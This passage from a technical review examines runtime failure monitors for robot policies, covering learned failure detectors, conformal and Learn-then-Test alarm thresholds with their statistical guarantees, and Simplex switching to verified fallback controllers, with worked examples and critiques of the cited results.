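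ReAP tries to raise the alarm before the robot moves. A detector first learns to score the risk in the current camera image. A predictor then estimates what the detector's encoding will be after the proposed actions, and the same detector scores that future encoding. An alarm from either part counts. Liu, Qing and colleagues measure performance with a balanced accuracy that gives more credit for earlier alarms. These are the results for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10:

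| Version | Time-weighted balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detector alone (current image) | 0.671 |
| Predictor alone (proposed actions) | 0.683 |
| Predictor given actions from another run | 0.618 |
| Predictor trained without actions | 0.520 |
| Detector and predictor together | 0.701 |

The gain from looking ahead is small. Across four combinations of policy and benchmark, the predictor averaged 0.693 and the detector 0.684, while the two together reached 0.708. The comparison with a predictor trained without actions probably exaggerates the value of the actions, because that predictor seems to have trained badly. It scored much lower than the detector's 0.671, even though it received the detector's encoding of the current image and could in principle have matched that score.

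ReAP's training labels may also limit its performance. In a failed run, the label rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If a robot reaches for the wrong object six seconds into a one-minute run, the label at that moment is only 0.1, which trains the monitor to score an early mistake as low risk.

The predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to each query of π0.5, so this kind of monitor is not necessarily too slow to use. Foresight uses a much larger world model, and Zhang and colleagues list the computation it needs as a main limitation.

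### When the model and the controller are wrong together

A learned world model can have the same gaps as the controller it monitors. ReAP learns from runs of the policy itself, and Foresight trains its predictor on runs from the same benchmark. Suppose a robot has only lifted light bottles and now has to lift a full one. The policy uses its usual grip. The world model was also trained only on light bottles, so it predicts that this one will rise with the gripper. A monitor that scores this prediction would see a success and would not raise an alarm.

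CheckVLA would handle this case better. Once the bottle starts to slip, the images no longer match the world model's forecast, and the mismatch sets off the alarm. But harmless surprises can also set it off. If the bottle is heavier than usual but the grip holds, the arm may lift it more slowly than predicted, and the monitor may interrupt a run that would have succeeded. CheckVLA would also miss a slip that its image encoding does not register. Its bound on false alarms does not apply when conditions differ from those in the calibration runs, and does not limit missed failures.

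Foresight's performance depended heavily on which policy produced its training runs. A version trained on runs of π0.5 reached an AUROC of 0.94 on a simpler policy called ACT, but one trained on ACT scored only 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses an object, moves on to the next and comes back later. ACT seldom recovers this way, so a monitor trained on ACT may misclassify the recovery as a failure.

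A monitor can use an ensemble to detect situations that its model can't predict reliably. Or tested this on recordings of the pusher with either the positions or the commands altered. Disagreement among five models separated altered from unaltered recordings with an AUROC of 0.828. The difference between the predicted and recorded positions did better, with 0.982, but the test favoured it because altering only the positions or only the commands creates such a difference. The five models can also share the same weaknesses, and Or warns that the absence of an alarm does not certify that a plan is safe.

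Training the world model on situations the policy has not seen probably helps more. CheckVLA's policy learned only from human demonstrations, while its monitor also trained on failed runs and on runs that researchers physically disturbed. The monitor therefore had examples of objects slipping and of the robot's base being knocked off course, which successful demonstrations rarely contain.

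## Alarm thresholds and their statistical guarantees

Every monitor described so far computes a score and needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from recorded runs to bound the false-alarm rate on new runs of the same kind. If engineers picked the threshold by eye, they would not know how many false alarms to expect. The bound does not depend on how the monitor works or how good it is, so a score of pure noise gets the same bound as an excellent probe.

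### A threshold from successful runs

With a constant threshold, a run sets off an alarm exactly when its highest score reaches the threshold. Only one number per run matters, the highest score *M*. Engineers take *n* successful runs that played no part in training the monitor, sort their highest scores, and use the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉.

Here *α* is the false-alarm rate they will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. Podolinsky and colleagues call this max-conformal prediction.

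The proof is a matter of counting. Suppose a new run also succeeds and is exchangeable with the calibration runs. Ties aside, its highest score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when all the runs are ranked together. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top *n* + 1 − *k* places, so

P(false alarm) = (*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With 19 successes and *α* at 5%, *k* is 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, and a new success exceeds it one time in 20. With 18 successes, *k* is still 19, but there is no nineteenth score, so the threshold must be infinite to keep the bound, and the monitor never raises an alarm. In general, a finite threshold requires at least 1/*α* − 1 successes, which is 99 for a 1% bound. With 12 successes, the lowest possible bound is 1/13, or 7.7%. Podolinsky and colleagues faced this limit on their real robot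 arm, where they had only 12 to 14 successes for each calibration.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. When the threshold is the highest score from 19 successful runs, the true rate exceeds 5% if all 19 scores fall below the 95th percentile for successful runs, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. An engineer who calibrates once has a 14% chance of a true rate above 10%, twice the intended rate, even if every assumption holds.

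### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold suits some scores badly. SAFE's summed score can only grow, so a total of 3 after five planning steps is a serious warning, while the same total after fifty steps may be normal. *SAFE* therefore uses a threshold that varies over time, following *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), which combined such a threshold with a score learned without any failed runs. In simplified form, the threshold at step *t* is

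*δ*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + *q* *w*ₜ,

where *μ*ₜ is the average score of successful runs at that step and *w*ₜ measures how much they vary. To find *q*, engineers compute one number for each calibration run,

*D* = maxₜ (*s*ₜ − *μ*ₜ) / *w*ₜ,

and take the *k*-th smallest, as before. Suppose successful runs average 0.2 at step 2 and 2.0 at step 20, with spreads of 0.1 and 0.5, and *q* comes out at 3. The thresholds are then 0.5 and 3.5. A run that scores 1.0 at step 2 sets off an alarm at once, whereas a constant threshold of 3.5 would have let it continue.

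Because *D* covers the whole run, the probability that a new successful run ever crosses the threshold is at most *α*. Setting a separate 5% threshold for each step would give a much weaker guarantee. If a run had 20 steps with independent scores, 64% of successful runs would cross at least one threshold. Real scores are similar from one step to the next, so fewer would.

Different runs should set the average and the width. An average fits the runs that produced it better than it fits a new one, so their deviations from it come out too small. Römer and colleagues avoid this by splitting the successes into one part for the average and another for the width, and only the second part counts towards *n*. They had 10 successes for each real-robot task, so the lowest bound this method could have given them is 1/11 without a split and 1/6 (17%) with an even split.

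FIPER raises an alarm only when two warnings occur simultaneously, which preserves the bound on false alarms. Every run that sets off both warnings also sets off each one, so the combined false-alarm rate cannot exceed either rate alone, however closely the two scores are related. If a monitor instead raises an alarm on either warning, and each warning has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the combined rate is only guaranteed to be at most 10%.

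SAFE chose the probe's settings by how well they worked on held-out runs of the training tasks, then calibrated the threshold on successful runs from the same set. The chosen settings may separate successes from failures unusually well on those runs. New successes would then score slightly higher than the calibration runs and set off more alarms than *α* allows. Podolinsky and colleagues use separate sets for choosing settings and calibrating the threshold.

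A constant threshold can work better than a time-varying one. Podolinsky and colleagues tried both on VLA-TuG's score, with a false-alarm target of 20%. On tasks the probe had seen in training, the constant threshold caught 73% of failures by their onset with a 19% false-alarm rate, while the time-varying threshold caught 54% with an 18% false-alarm rate. A time-varying threshold is less necessary for VLA-TuG's score than for SAFE's running total, because VLA-TuG's score stays between 0 and 1 and can fall after rising.

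### What the bound leaves out

The conformal threshold is computed from successful runs only, so the bound does not cover missed failures, and even a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it.

The bound also applies to the whole mixture of runs rather than to any single task or situation. Suppose a robot does ten tasks equally often, and its monitor raises a false alarm in half the successful runs on one task and never on the others. The overall false alarm rate is about 5%, so a 5% bound would still hold, but an operator who works only with that one task would find the monitor useless. Calibrating each task separately solves this, but a 5% bound then requires 19 successful runs per task.

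Exchangeability is the most fragile condition. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy it, but a new task, a moved camera or a retrained policy can break it. Lighting changes can also break it, for example if the calibration runs were all recorded on one bright morning and the robot then works through the winter. In all these cases the alarm still operates, but its false-alarm rate is no longer bounded.

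SAFE calibrated on familiar tasks and measured false alarms on new ones. The false alarm rate stayed close to *α* in two of five combinations of model and benchmark and exceeded it in the other three. None of the other methods it tested stayed within the bound consistently either.

### Bounding early misses as well

Podolinsky and colleagues wanted a threshold that limits false alarms and catches enough failures in time. They used Learn-then-Test, a general method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which requires both successful calibration runs and failed ones with known onsets. The engineer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate *α*, a minimum early detection rate *β*, and a small probability *δ* that the procedure goes wrong. For VLA-TuG, *δ* was 10%.

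The procedure starts with a grid of 181 possible thresholds between almost 0 and almost 1. For each one, it asks how surprising the calibration results would be if the threshold missed a target. Suppose *F* of the *n*ₛ successful runs have an alarm and *U* of the *n*_f failed runs have no alarm by the onset. Both counts follow binomial distributions, which give two exact p-values:

*p*₁ = P(Bin(*n*ₛ, *α*) ≤ *F*) and *p*₂ = P(Bin(*n*_f, 1 − *β*) ≤ *U*).

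The first p-value is the chance of seeing so few false alarms if the true rate were as high as *α*. The second is the chance of seeing so few early misses if the true early detection rate were only *β*. A threshold must pass both tests, so the larger p-value determines whether it passes.

Testing 181 thresholds increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore start at 40 points on the grid and work upwards from each, accepting thresholds until one fails. Because each walk stops at its first failure, it can accept a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one it meets, so it needs no correction for the number of steps. Each walk gets an error allowance of 0.1/40, or 0.0025, which keeps the total allowance at 10%. From the accepted thresholds, they pick the one that caught the most calibration failures early. If no threshold passes, the procedure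 returns none, which they call abstaining.

To pass the tests, a threshold must beat its targets by a wide margin on the calibration data. For example, the targets might be at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection. With 80 successes and 100 failures, roughly the size of VLA-TuG's calibration sets in simulation, a threshold passes only if it raises alarms in no more than 6 successes (7.5%) and catches at least 50 failures early.

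In return, the guarantee is stronger than the conformal one. With a probability of at least 90%, every threshold the calibration set yields has true rates that meet both targets. Max-conformal prediction controls only the false-alarm rate, and only on average over calibration sets. The stronger guarantee needs far more data. With 14 successes and no false alarms among them, the lowest false-alarm rate these settings could certify was 35%, compared with 7% for max-conformal prediction. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore left the real robot out of this part of their evaluation.

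### VLA-TuG's results

They repeated the simulated experiment 14 times on LIBERO-X, varying the split between seen and unseen tasks or the random seed. For each false-alarm target, they report the highest early-detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the experiments. The percentages for Learn-then-Test count only the experiments in which it found a threshold.

| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Threshold found | False-alarm target held, unseen tasks | Early-detection target held, unseen tasks | False-alarm target held by max-conformal, unseen tasks |
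|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – | 50% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% |

On seen tasks, the false-alarm and early-detection targets both held in every experiment with a certified threshold. For false-alarm targets of 15% and above, Learn-then-Test certified no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. This number could not exceed 7, because Podolinsky and colleagues chose early-detection targets that at least half of the experiments could meet. For a false-alarm target of 10%, no early-detection target on their list could be met in that many experiments.

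An engineer who gets an abstention learns before deployment that the monitor or the calibration data can't support the requirement. But the requirements that did pass are modest. A monitor certified for 20% false alarms and 35% early detection may still miss 65% of failures or detect them late. The guarantee applies to a pair of targets fixed in advance, so an engineer who responds to an abstention by lowering the target until it passes weakens the guarantee.

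Max-conformal thresholds met the false-alarm target in only 57–71% of experiments on seen tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues call this a false sense of safety, which seems unfair because max-conformal prediction bounds the average false-alarm rate. The averages were below their targets, at 9.3% for a target of 10%, 19.2% for 20% and 46.1% for 50%. Rates in individual experiments should fall on both sides of the target. Each experiment also measured its rate on fewer than about 100 held-out successes, which adds several percentage points of noise.

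The advantage on unseen tasks is real, but it comes from caution. Nothing in Learn-then-Test corrects for a change in conditions. Its margin simply leaves room for the false-alarm rate to rise before it passes the target. Compare Learn-then-Test at a 20% target with max-conformal prediction at 10%:

| | False alarms, seen tasks | Early detection, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Early detection, unseen tasks |
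|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% target | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Max-conformal, 10% target | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |

The two methods produce nearly the same monitor. An engineer could get most of the robustness by halving *α* in the simpler method, but would have no guarantee on missed failures. At equal targets of 20%, max-conformal thresholds raised alarms more readily on unseen tasks, so they caught far more failures early (61.8%) but also raised far more false alarms (37.2%).

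The percentages for unseen tasks are rough because they come from few experiments. An 86% success rate is six experiments out of seven, and the 14 experiments used only ten different sets of unseen tasks. The experiments with certified thresholds may also have been the easier ones. The paper's abstract says other calibration methods achieved at most 21% on unseen tasks, but its full results show 29% for the time-varying threshold at a 15% target.

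### The chance that an alarm is right

*SAFE* states that a score outside the band allows one to declare a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − *α*. This confidence refers to the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. With *α* at 5%, that share should be at least 95%, but far fewer than 95% of alarms may be right if failures are rare, so an operator who hears an alarm can't take 1 − *α* as the probability that the run will fail.

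Let *π* be the share of runs that fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a run with an alarm fails is

P(failure | alarm) = *πT* / (*πT* + (1 − *π*)*F*),

where *T* is the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. The expression rises with *T* and falls with *F*. Learn-then-Test guarantees that *F* is at most *α* and that the early detection rate is at least *β*. Early detections are a subset of all detections, so *T* is at least *β* as well. Putting in the worst allowed values gives a lower bound:

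P(failure | alarm) ≥ *πβ* / (*πβ* + (1 − *π*)*α*).

A threshold calibrated only for false alarms cannot give such a bound, because *T* could be close to zero.

With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.6, the bound is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, if half of all runs fail. If 5% fail, it is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.19), or about 14%. An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by at least *β*/*α*, which is 3 here, so even odds become at least 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become at least 3 to 19.

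Raising the bound back to 75% at a failure rate of 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1%. With VLA-TuG's settings, certifying that rate would take about 570 successful calibration runs with no false alarms. More reliable robots make it easier to collect these successful runs but harder to collect the failures that the early-detection test needs.

VLA-TuG's bounds ranged from 58% to 71% across the six certified pairs of targets. The highest was for the pair with 20% false alarms and 35% early detection. The bounds are high partly because the robot failed often, in 1,258 of 2,180 runs on LIBERO-X. For a robot that failed in one run out of 20, the same monitor's bound would be 8% instead of 71%.

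The bound held in every certified experiment on seen tasks and in 70–100% of those on unseen tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues attribute the misses to differences in how often the robot failed, and report that using the unseen tasks' own failure rates removes most of the misses. Their results only partly support this. The correction fixed both misses at the 40% false-alarm target, but at the 50% target misses rose from three to four out of ten. The false-alarm rate at that target had exceeded its limit in most experiments, which correcting *π* cannot fix.

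### Calibrating for changed conditions

Engineers who know roughly how conditions will change can include those changes in the calibration runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) did this with SAFE's probe. It added distracting objects to the scene, reworded the instructions, or did both, and reran the unchanged policy under each new condition. It then used the new runs to train the probe, to calibrate its threshold, or both.

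The tests used stronger changes than the added runs did. In simulation, the probe was trained on one LIBERO suite and tested on LIBERO-Plus, an altered version of the benchmark. On a real Franka arm, the test runs included new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The table gives the F1 score averaged over values of *α* from 0.1 to 0.9. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

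| Altered runs used for | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (SAFE) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Training | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always predicting failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement came from training. Altered calibration runs alone never raised average F1 by more than 0.04, and on the real arm with π0, every version did worse than always predicting failure. The average also includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as *α* = 0.9. At *α* = 0.1, altered calibration runs alone raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.88 for π0 in simulation and changed it by no more than 0.01 in the other three tests.

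Rajaprakash and colleagues also report clear gains in AUROC, including from calibration alone (from 0.33 to 0.44 for π0 in simulation). Calibration does not change the probe's scores, but they compute the area using only the thresholds that their values of *α* produce, so it can grow only because those thresholds cover a wider range of false-alarm rates. For the same reason, their AUROC values below 0.5 do not mean that a probe did worse than chance.

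Calibration is meant to keep the false-alarm rate below *α*, but F1 and AUROC do not show whether it did. Some of the thresholds could not have guaranteed that bound. For π0 on the real arm, the ordinary calibration set had 14 successes, and a 2% bound needs at least 49. A strict conformal threshold at *α* = 0.02 would therefore never have raised an alarm, yet the reported F1 of 0.15 is only possible if some alarms were raised.

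Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore exchangeability under arbitrary changes. Calibrating on runs from mixed conditions bounds the false-alarm rate for new runs from the same mixture, but not necessarily for each condition in it. Suppose half of the calibration successes come from altered scenes and *α* is 10%. If all the false alarms occur in altered scenes, the rate there can reach 20%, and a robot that moved permanently to such a scene would keep that rate. A stricter approach would calibrate a threshold for each condition and use the highest. The bound would then hold in every condition included in the calibration, but the monitor would catch fewer failures.

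Adding more kinds of change does not reliably help. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that pooling a larger set of changes, including lighting and table texture, generally did worse than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions. That pair gave the best F1 for both models in simulation, but for π0 it had the lowest AUROC, 0.28, compared with 0.47 for visual changes alone.

Engineers can also recalibrate while the robot works. Podolinsky and colleagues measured a computation time of less than 2 milliseconds per pair of targets, and they suggest keeping a moving average of the failure rate for the bound on alarm precision. Getting labels is harder, because if every alarm stops the robot or hands control to a fallback, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded. The remaining runs have low scores, so a threshold calibrated only on their successes would drift downwards and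 raise more and more false alarms. Where a failure does no harm, engineers could get the missing outcomes by letting a random sample of flagged runs continue.

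## Safety guarantees for the switched system

The safety guarantee of a Simplex system comes from a proof about the fallback controller and the rule for switching to it. The proof assumes nothing about the learned controller, which may be badly trained or broken. The guarantee cannot depend on a white-box monitor, because even a well-calibrated one misses some failures.

### The proof by induction

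Let *f*(*s*, *u*) be the state that follows when the system takes action *u* in state *s*, and let *β*(*s*) be the fallback's action. Phan and colleagues define the recoverable set *R* as the largest set that contains no unsafe states and satisfies

*s* ∈ *R* ⇒ *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) ∈ *R*.

If the system starts in the set *R*, the fallback controller keeps it there. At each decision, the decision module predicts the state *f*(*s*, *u*) that would result from taking the learned controller's proposed action *u* in the current state *s*. If the predicted state is in *R*, the module allows the action; otherwise, the fallback controller acts.

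Suppose the system starts in *R*. If it is in *R* at one decision, it is also in *R* at the next, because either the proposed action passed the check or the fallback acted, and the fallback keeps the system in *R* by definition. By induction, the system never leaves *R* and so never becomes unsafe. If disturbances make several next states possible, all of them must be in *R*. The system must also avoid unsafe states between decisions.

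Take a car that approaches a wall at speed *v* from distance *d*. The decision module acts every *T* seconds, and the fallback brakes at the maximum deceleration *a*. If the learned controller proposes an acceleration *u* (negative for braking), the car covers *vT* + *uT*²/2 before the next decision and reaches a speed of *v* + *uT*. It must still be able to stop after that, so the action may go ahead only if

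*d* ≥ *vT* + *uT*²/2 + (*v* + *uT*)²/(2*a*).

At 10 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs these distances:

| Proposed action | Decision every 0.5 s | Decision every 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 17.35 m | 11.41 m |
| Hold speed | 15.00 m | 11.00 m |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 13.90 m | 10.80 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 10.00 m | 10.00 m |

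More frequent decisions let the learned controller stay in control until the car is closer to the wall. The last row shows the fallback's own action. While the car brakes fully, its stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance it covers, so a car with enough room to stop at one decision still has enough at the next.

Few systems have a formula for *R*. Hobbs and colleagues describe two alternatives. Engineers can compute a recoverable set before deployment, though for complex systems the result is often much smaller than the true one. Or the decision module can simulate the fallback from the predicted next state and check that it safely reaches a small set of states that engineers already trust, such as those where the system is standing still. This usually covers more states, but the longer the simulation runs, the more it depends on an accurate model.

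### What a white-box monitor does to the proof

Phan and colleagues call the rule that triggers the fallback the *forward switching condition*. It must be true whenever the proposed action would lead out of *R*, but it may also be true at other times, so a white-box monitor can add its own alarms. Each added alarm replaces an action that had passed the check with the fallback's action. Because the fallback is safe everywhere in *R*, the proof holds even if the monitor raises its alarms at random.

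The proof fails if the monitor may overrule the check. Suppose the car is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, the system chooses an action every half second, and the learned controller proposes to accelerate. The check rejects this action, but the monitor allows it because the controller's confidence is high. Half a second later, the car is 6.75 metres from the wall and needs 12.1 metres to stop. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at about 7.3 metres per second. If the fallback had acted at once, the car would have stopped 2 metres from the wall. A statistical bound on the monitor's errors could limit how often such collisions happen, but the system would no longer have a proof that they never happen.

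RADICS's confidence rule passes this test because even full confidence can delay the switch only until the system reaches the edge of the danger region. The rule for returning control also passes, since high confidence is necessary but not sufficient.

An implementation could still break the rule. In the simple formula given earlier, if the questionable region begins at a margin of 2 and the danger region at 1, a faulty confidence of 1.2 would delay the switch until the margin was 0.8. A separate check can prevent this by forcing the switch at the edge of the danger region without using the confidence. The danger region must also be large enough that no single action from outside it can lead to a state from which the fallback can't recover. The induction needs this condition, which is stronger than RADICS's requirement that no single action from outside the region lead straight to failure.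 The margin at the region's edge must therefore cover both the margin lost before the next decision and the margin lost after the switch.

A different design lets the learned controller continue after one of its safety conditions fails. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) combines two monitors for a simulated racing car. One checks a condition under which the car has been proved able to reach its next waypoint at an acceptable speed. The other computes all positions the car could reach within a short time and checks them for collisions. If only the waypoint condition fails, the neural network keeps control, because disturbances often cause small violations and switching to a cautious fallback would slow the car each time.

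The collision check alone does not support the induction, because it can accept a state in which the car is already too close to a wall to stop. For recovery, Lin and colleagues store a state that met both conditions, and the fallback steers towards it. They assume that such a state is always within reach, but their method finds one by sampling, so it does not guarantee the recovery that the induction requires.

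### Conditions for switching back

In early Simplex systems, the switch was one-way, and only a person could reverse it. This makes sense if nobody has corrected the learned controller, since it may repeat its mistake as soon as it regains control. At the other extreme, some systems return control as soon as the forward switching condition is no longer true. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the resulting oscillation can be fast enough to wear out actuators and make the ride uncomfortable.

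The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues adds a *reverse switching condition* for returning control from the fallback to the learned controller. It is stricter than requiring the forward switching condition to be false. One version simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control only if the forward condition would stay false throughout. Another requires the current state to be far enough from the nearest state that would trigger a switch to the fallback. (The paper's formula uses the farthest such state, evidently by mistake.) Their simulated obstacle-avoiding rover uses such a distance rule. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres, and the learned controller regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

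The choice of return condition affects performance but not safety, as long as the first action after the return is also safe. Phan and colleagues' decision module doesn't run the forward check at the return, so their return condition must rule out an immediate forward switch.

### Retraining while the fallback drives

Neural Simplex also tries to correct the learned controller before it returns. While the fallback runs the system, the network continues to propose actions. A simulation works out where each proposal would have led, and reinforcement learning updates the network with the reward

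*r* = *r*_unrecov if the forward switching condition is true, and *r*_perf otherwise.

Phan and colleagues train the network with a large penalty for unrecoverable actions and a reward for good performance. They never train it on the fallback's own actions, because it might learn to imitate the fallback's cautious behaviour. A test on an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, supports penalising unrecoverable actions. When training replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's, the trained network proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, because it had never been penalised for one. When training kept the unrecoverable actions and penalised them, the network proposed none in any run.

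The rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Over 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456 and drove for 70,974 steps, each of which allowed one retraining update. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions:

| Training of the network | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that reached the target | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
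| Initial training only | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| Plus 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| Plus 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| Plus 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 970 | 22 |
| Plus 3 million updates of ordinary training | 78 | 879 | 43 |

Retraining worked much better than additional ordinary training, probably because it concentrated on states near the switching boundary, whereas ordinary training started from random positions. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so part of the gain may be specific to this course. The remaining 8 runs show that the rover still needs its fallback.

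The other two case studies started with networks that Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained, which left more room for improvement. On the pendulum, retraining cut the number of test runs with an unrecoverable action from 976 to 0 out of 1,000. On an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, it cut the number from 1,000 to 0. The pancreas's fallback can only switch off the insulin pump, since nothing can remove insulin already given. During retraining, 250 of the first 400 runs triggered the fallback, but none of the next 9,600 did. The paper reports only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each led to retraining.

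The Simplex proof still holds after the network is retrained, because it doesn't depend on any property of the network. A white-box monitor fitted to the old network may not work on the new one, so engineers would have to check it again after each retraining.

### Switching too fast

A stable controller brings the system back to its target after a disturbance, but switching between two stable controllers can make the system unstable. Suppose two controllers pull a 1-kilogram weight towards a centre point with a force proportional to its distance from that point. The stiff controller pulls with 4 newtons per metre and the soft one with 1. With a little friction, either controller alone brings the weight to rest.

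Suppose the weight is released 1 metre from the centre under the stiff controller. Ignoring friction, it passes the centre at 2 metres per second. If the soft controller takes over there, the weight travels 2 metres before it stops. If the stiff controller takes over at that point, the weight passes the centre at 4 metres per second, and switching back to the soft controller there lets it travel 4 metres. Each round of switches doubles the swing and quadruples its energy.

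A minimum waiting time, or *dwell time*, gives friction time to remove this energy. If friction halves the energy every 5 seconds, a round of switches must take more than 10 seconds for the swing to shrink overall. In a Simplex system, the waiting time applies to the fallback because the learned controller has no stability guarantee, so waiting while it runs might not reduce the energy.

The induction requires only that the fallback stay inside *R*. This is a weaker requirement than stability, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* calls a necessary condition for safety. A robot that weaves forever within its lane is safe, and the forward check stops the weaving from growing past the edge of *R*. In a correct Simplex system, fast switching therefore harms performance and hardware more than safety.

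The same paper also shows how much a waiting time can slow the system. Its robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path. In about 1.19 million simulations of the fallback, the longest recovery took 12.45 seconds, which became the minimum waiting time. On a track with square corners, the learned controller alone averaged 0.730 metres per second but strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path. Adding the fallback reduced the largest deviation to 0.708 metres, but it also reduced the average speed to 0.492 metres per second, almost the same as the fallback's own 0.490. At that speed, the robot covers about 6 metres during the wait, which is most of a 7.5-metre side of the track.

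### Several fallback controllers

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tries to give the learned controller more room to act by using several fallbacks and a recoverable set that depends on the path ahead. A fallback that can recover from a large error on a straight path may not be able to do so on a tight bend, so a set that is valid for all bends is unnecessarily small on most of the route.

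Before deployment, they divide the possible curvatures into ranges. For each fallback they first find an ellipsoid around the path,

*x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ *c*,

within which the robot's error *x* provably shrinks at any curvature. They then compute, for each range *k*, a set *A*ₖ of states from which the fallback reaches this ellipsoid without breaking the safety limit. While the robot drives, the decision module finds the curvatures it could meet during a recovery and takes the states common to their sets:

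*A* = ⋂ₖ *A*ₖ.

Fewer curvatures ahead means fewer sets to satisfy, so *A* can only grow. The learned controller may act if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted next state, and the decision module stores which one. When no fallback qualifies for the controller's next proposal, the stored one takes over. The induction still holds because this fallback was certified for the robot's current state. During a recovery, control can pass only to a fallback with a shorter maximum recovery time, so it cannot switch back and forth between fallbacks.

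This design has no fixed waiting time. The learned controller regains control when

*x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ *αc*,

where *α* is between 0 and 1. The gap between this boundary and the one for switching to the fallback provides hysteresis, which makes rapid switching less likely. Jäger and colleagues also argue that the system remains stable however often it switches inside the ellipsoid. Their proof covers the fallback at different curvatures, but the learned controller has no such proof, so the argument doesn't extend to switches between the two.

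The published algorithm also sends the learned controller's first action after it regains control straight to the robot, without the forward check. This is safe only if no single action can take the robot from the smaller ellipsoid out of the recoverable set. Running the check there too would remove the need for this assumption and add little delay, since the decision module takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most. Jäger and colleagues report that the system stayed safe when they injected faults, and that it also protected a controller trained by imitation.

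### Checking plans instead of proving the fallback

Some fallbacks are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof of the fallback with checks while the system runs. "Black-box" refers to the two controllers, which nobody has to examine or verify, and not to the monitor. The decision module needs a good model of the system.

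At each step, the learned controller proposes an action and the fallback extends it into a complete plan, such as "take this action, then steer to the roadside and stop". The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the system would stay safe throughout the plan and forever afterwards while repeating its last command. If the module accepts the plan, it stores the plan and carries out the first action. If it rejects the plan or runs out of time, it carries out the next action of the plan already stored.

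This induction is on the stored plan. The system must start with a safe plan, and each step either continues that plan or replaces it with another safe one, so a wrong fallback can't cause an accident. A decision module that rejected everything would be safe too, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned controller keeps control throughout if it always proposes recoverable actions, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

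Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16s that flew towards one another across a circle. The fallback used neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft under the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With 15 aircraft, it kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart. It also interfered less than the networks alone. With four aircraft, the networks kept a separation of at least 5,342 feet, while Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly straighter paths and pass at 1,600 feet.

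The simulation could be too slow for many aircraft. It ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a computer simulating 15 aircraft one after another could look only about 7 seconds ahead within the two-second decision period, while the aircraft start almost a minute from the centre. Parallel computation would help. When checks take too long, the system stays safe by following its stored plan instead of the learned controller.

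A stored plan can't react to disturbances. When Mehmood and colleagues added uncertainty about the speed of simulated ground robots, the range of possible positions widened with every step of the plan. A white-box monitor could safely reject new plans, but a long false alarm would make the system carry out the whole stored plan. A car, for example, would end up parked at the roadside.

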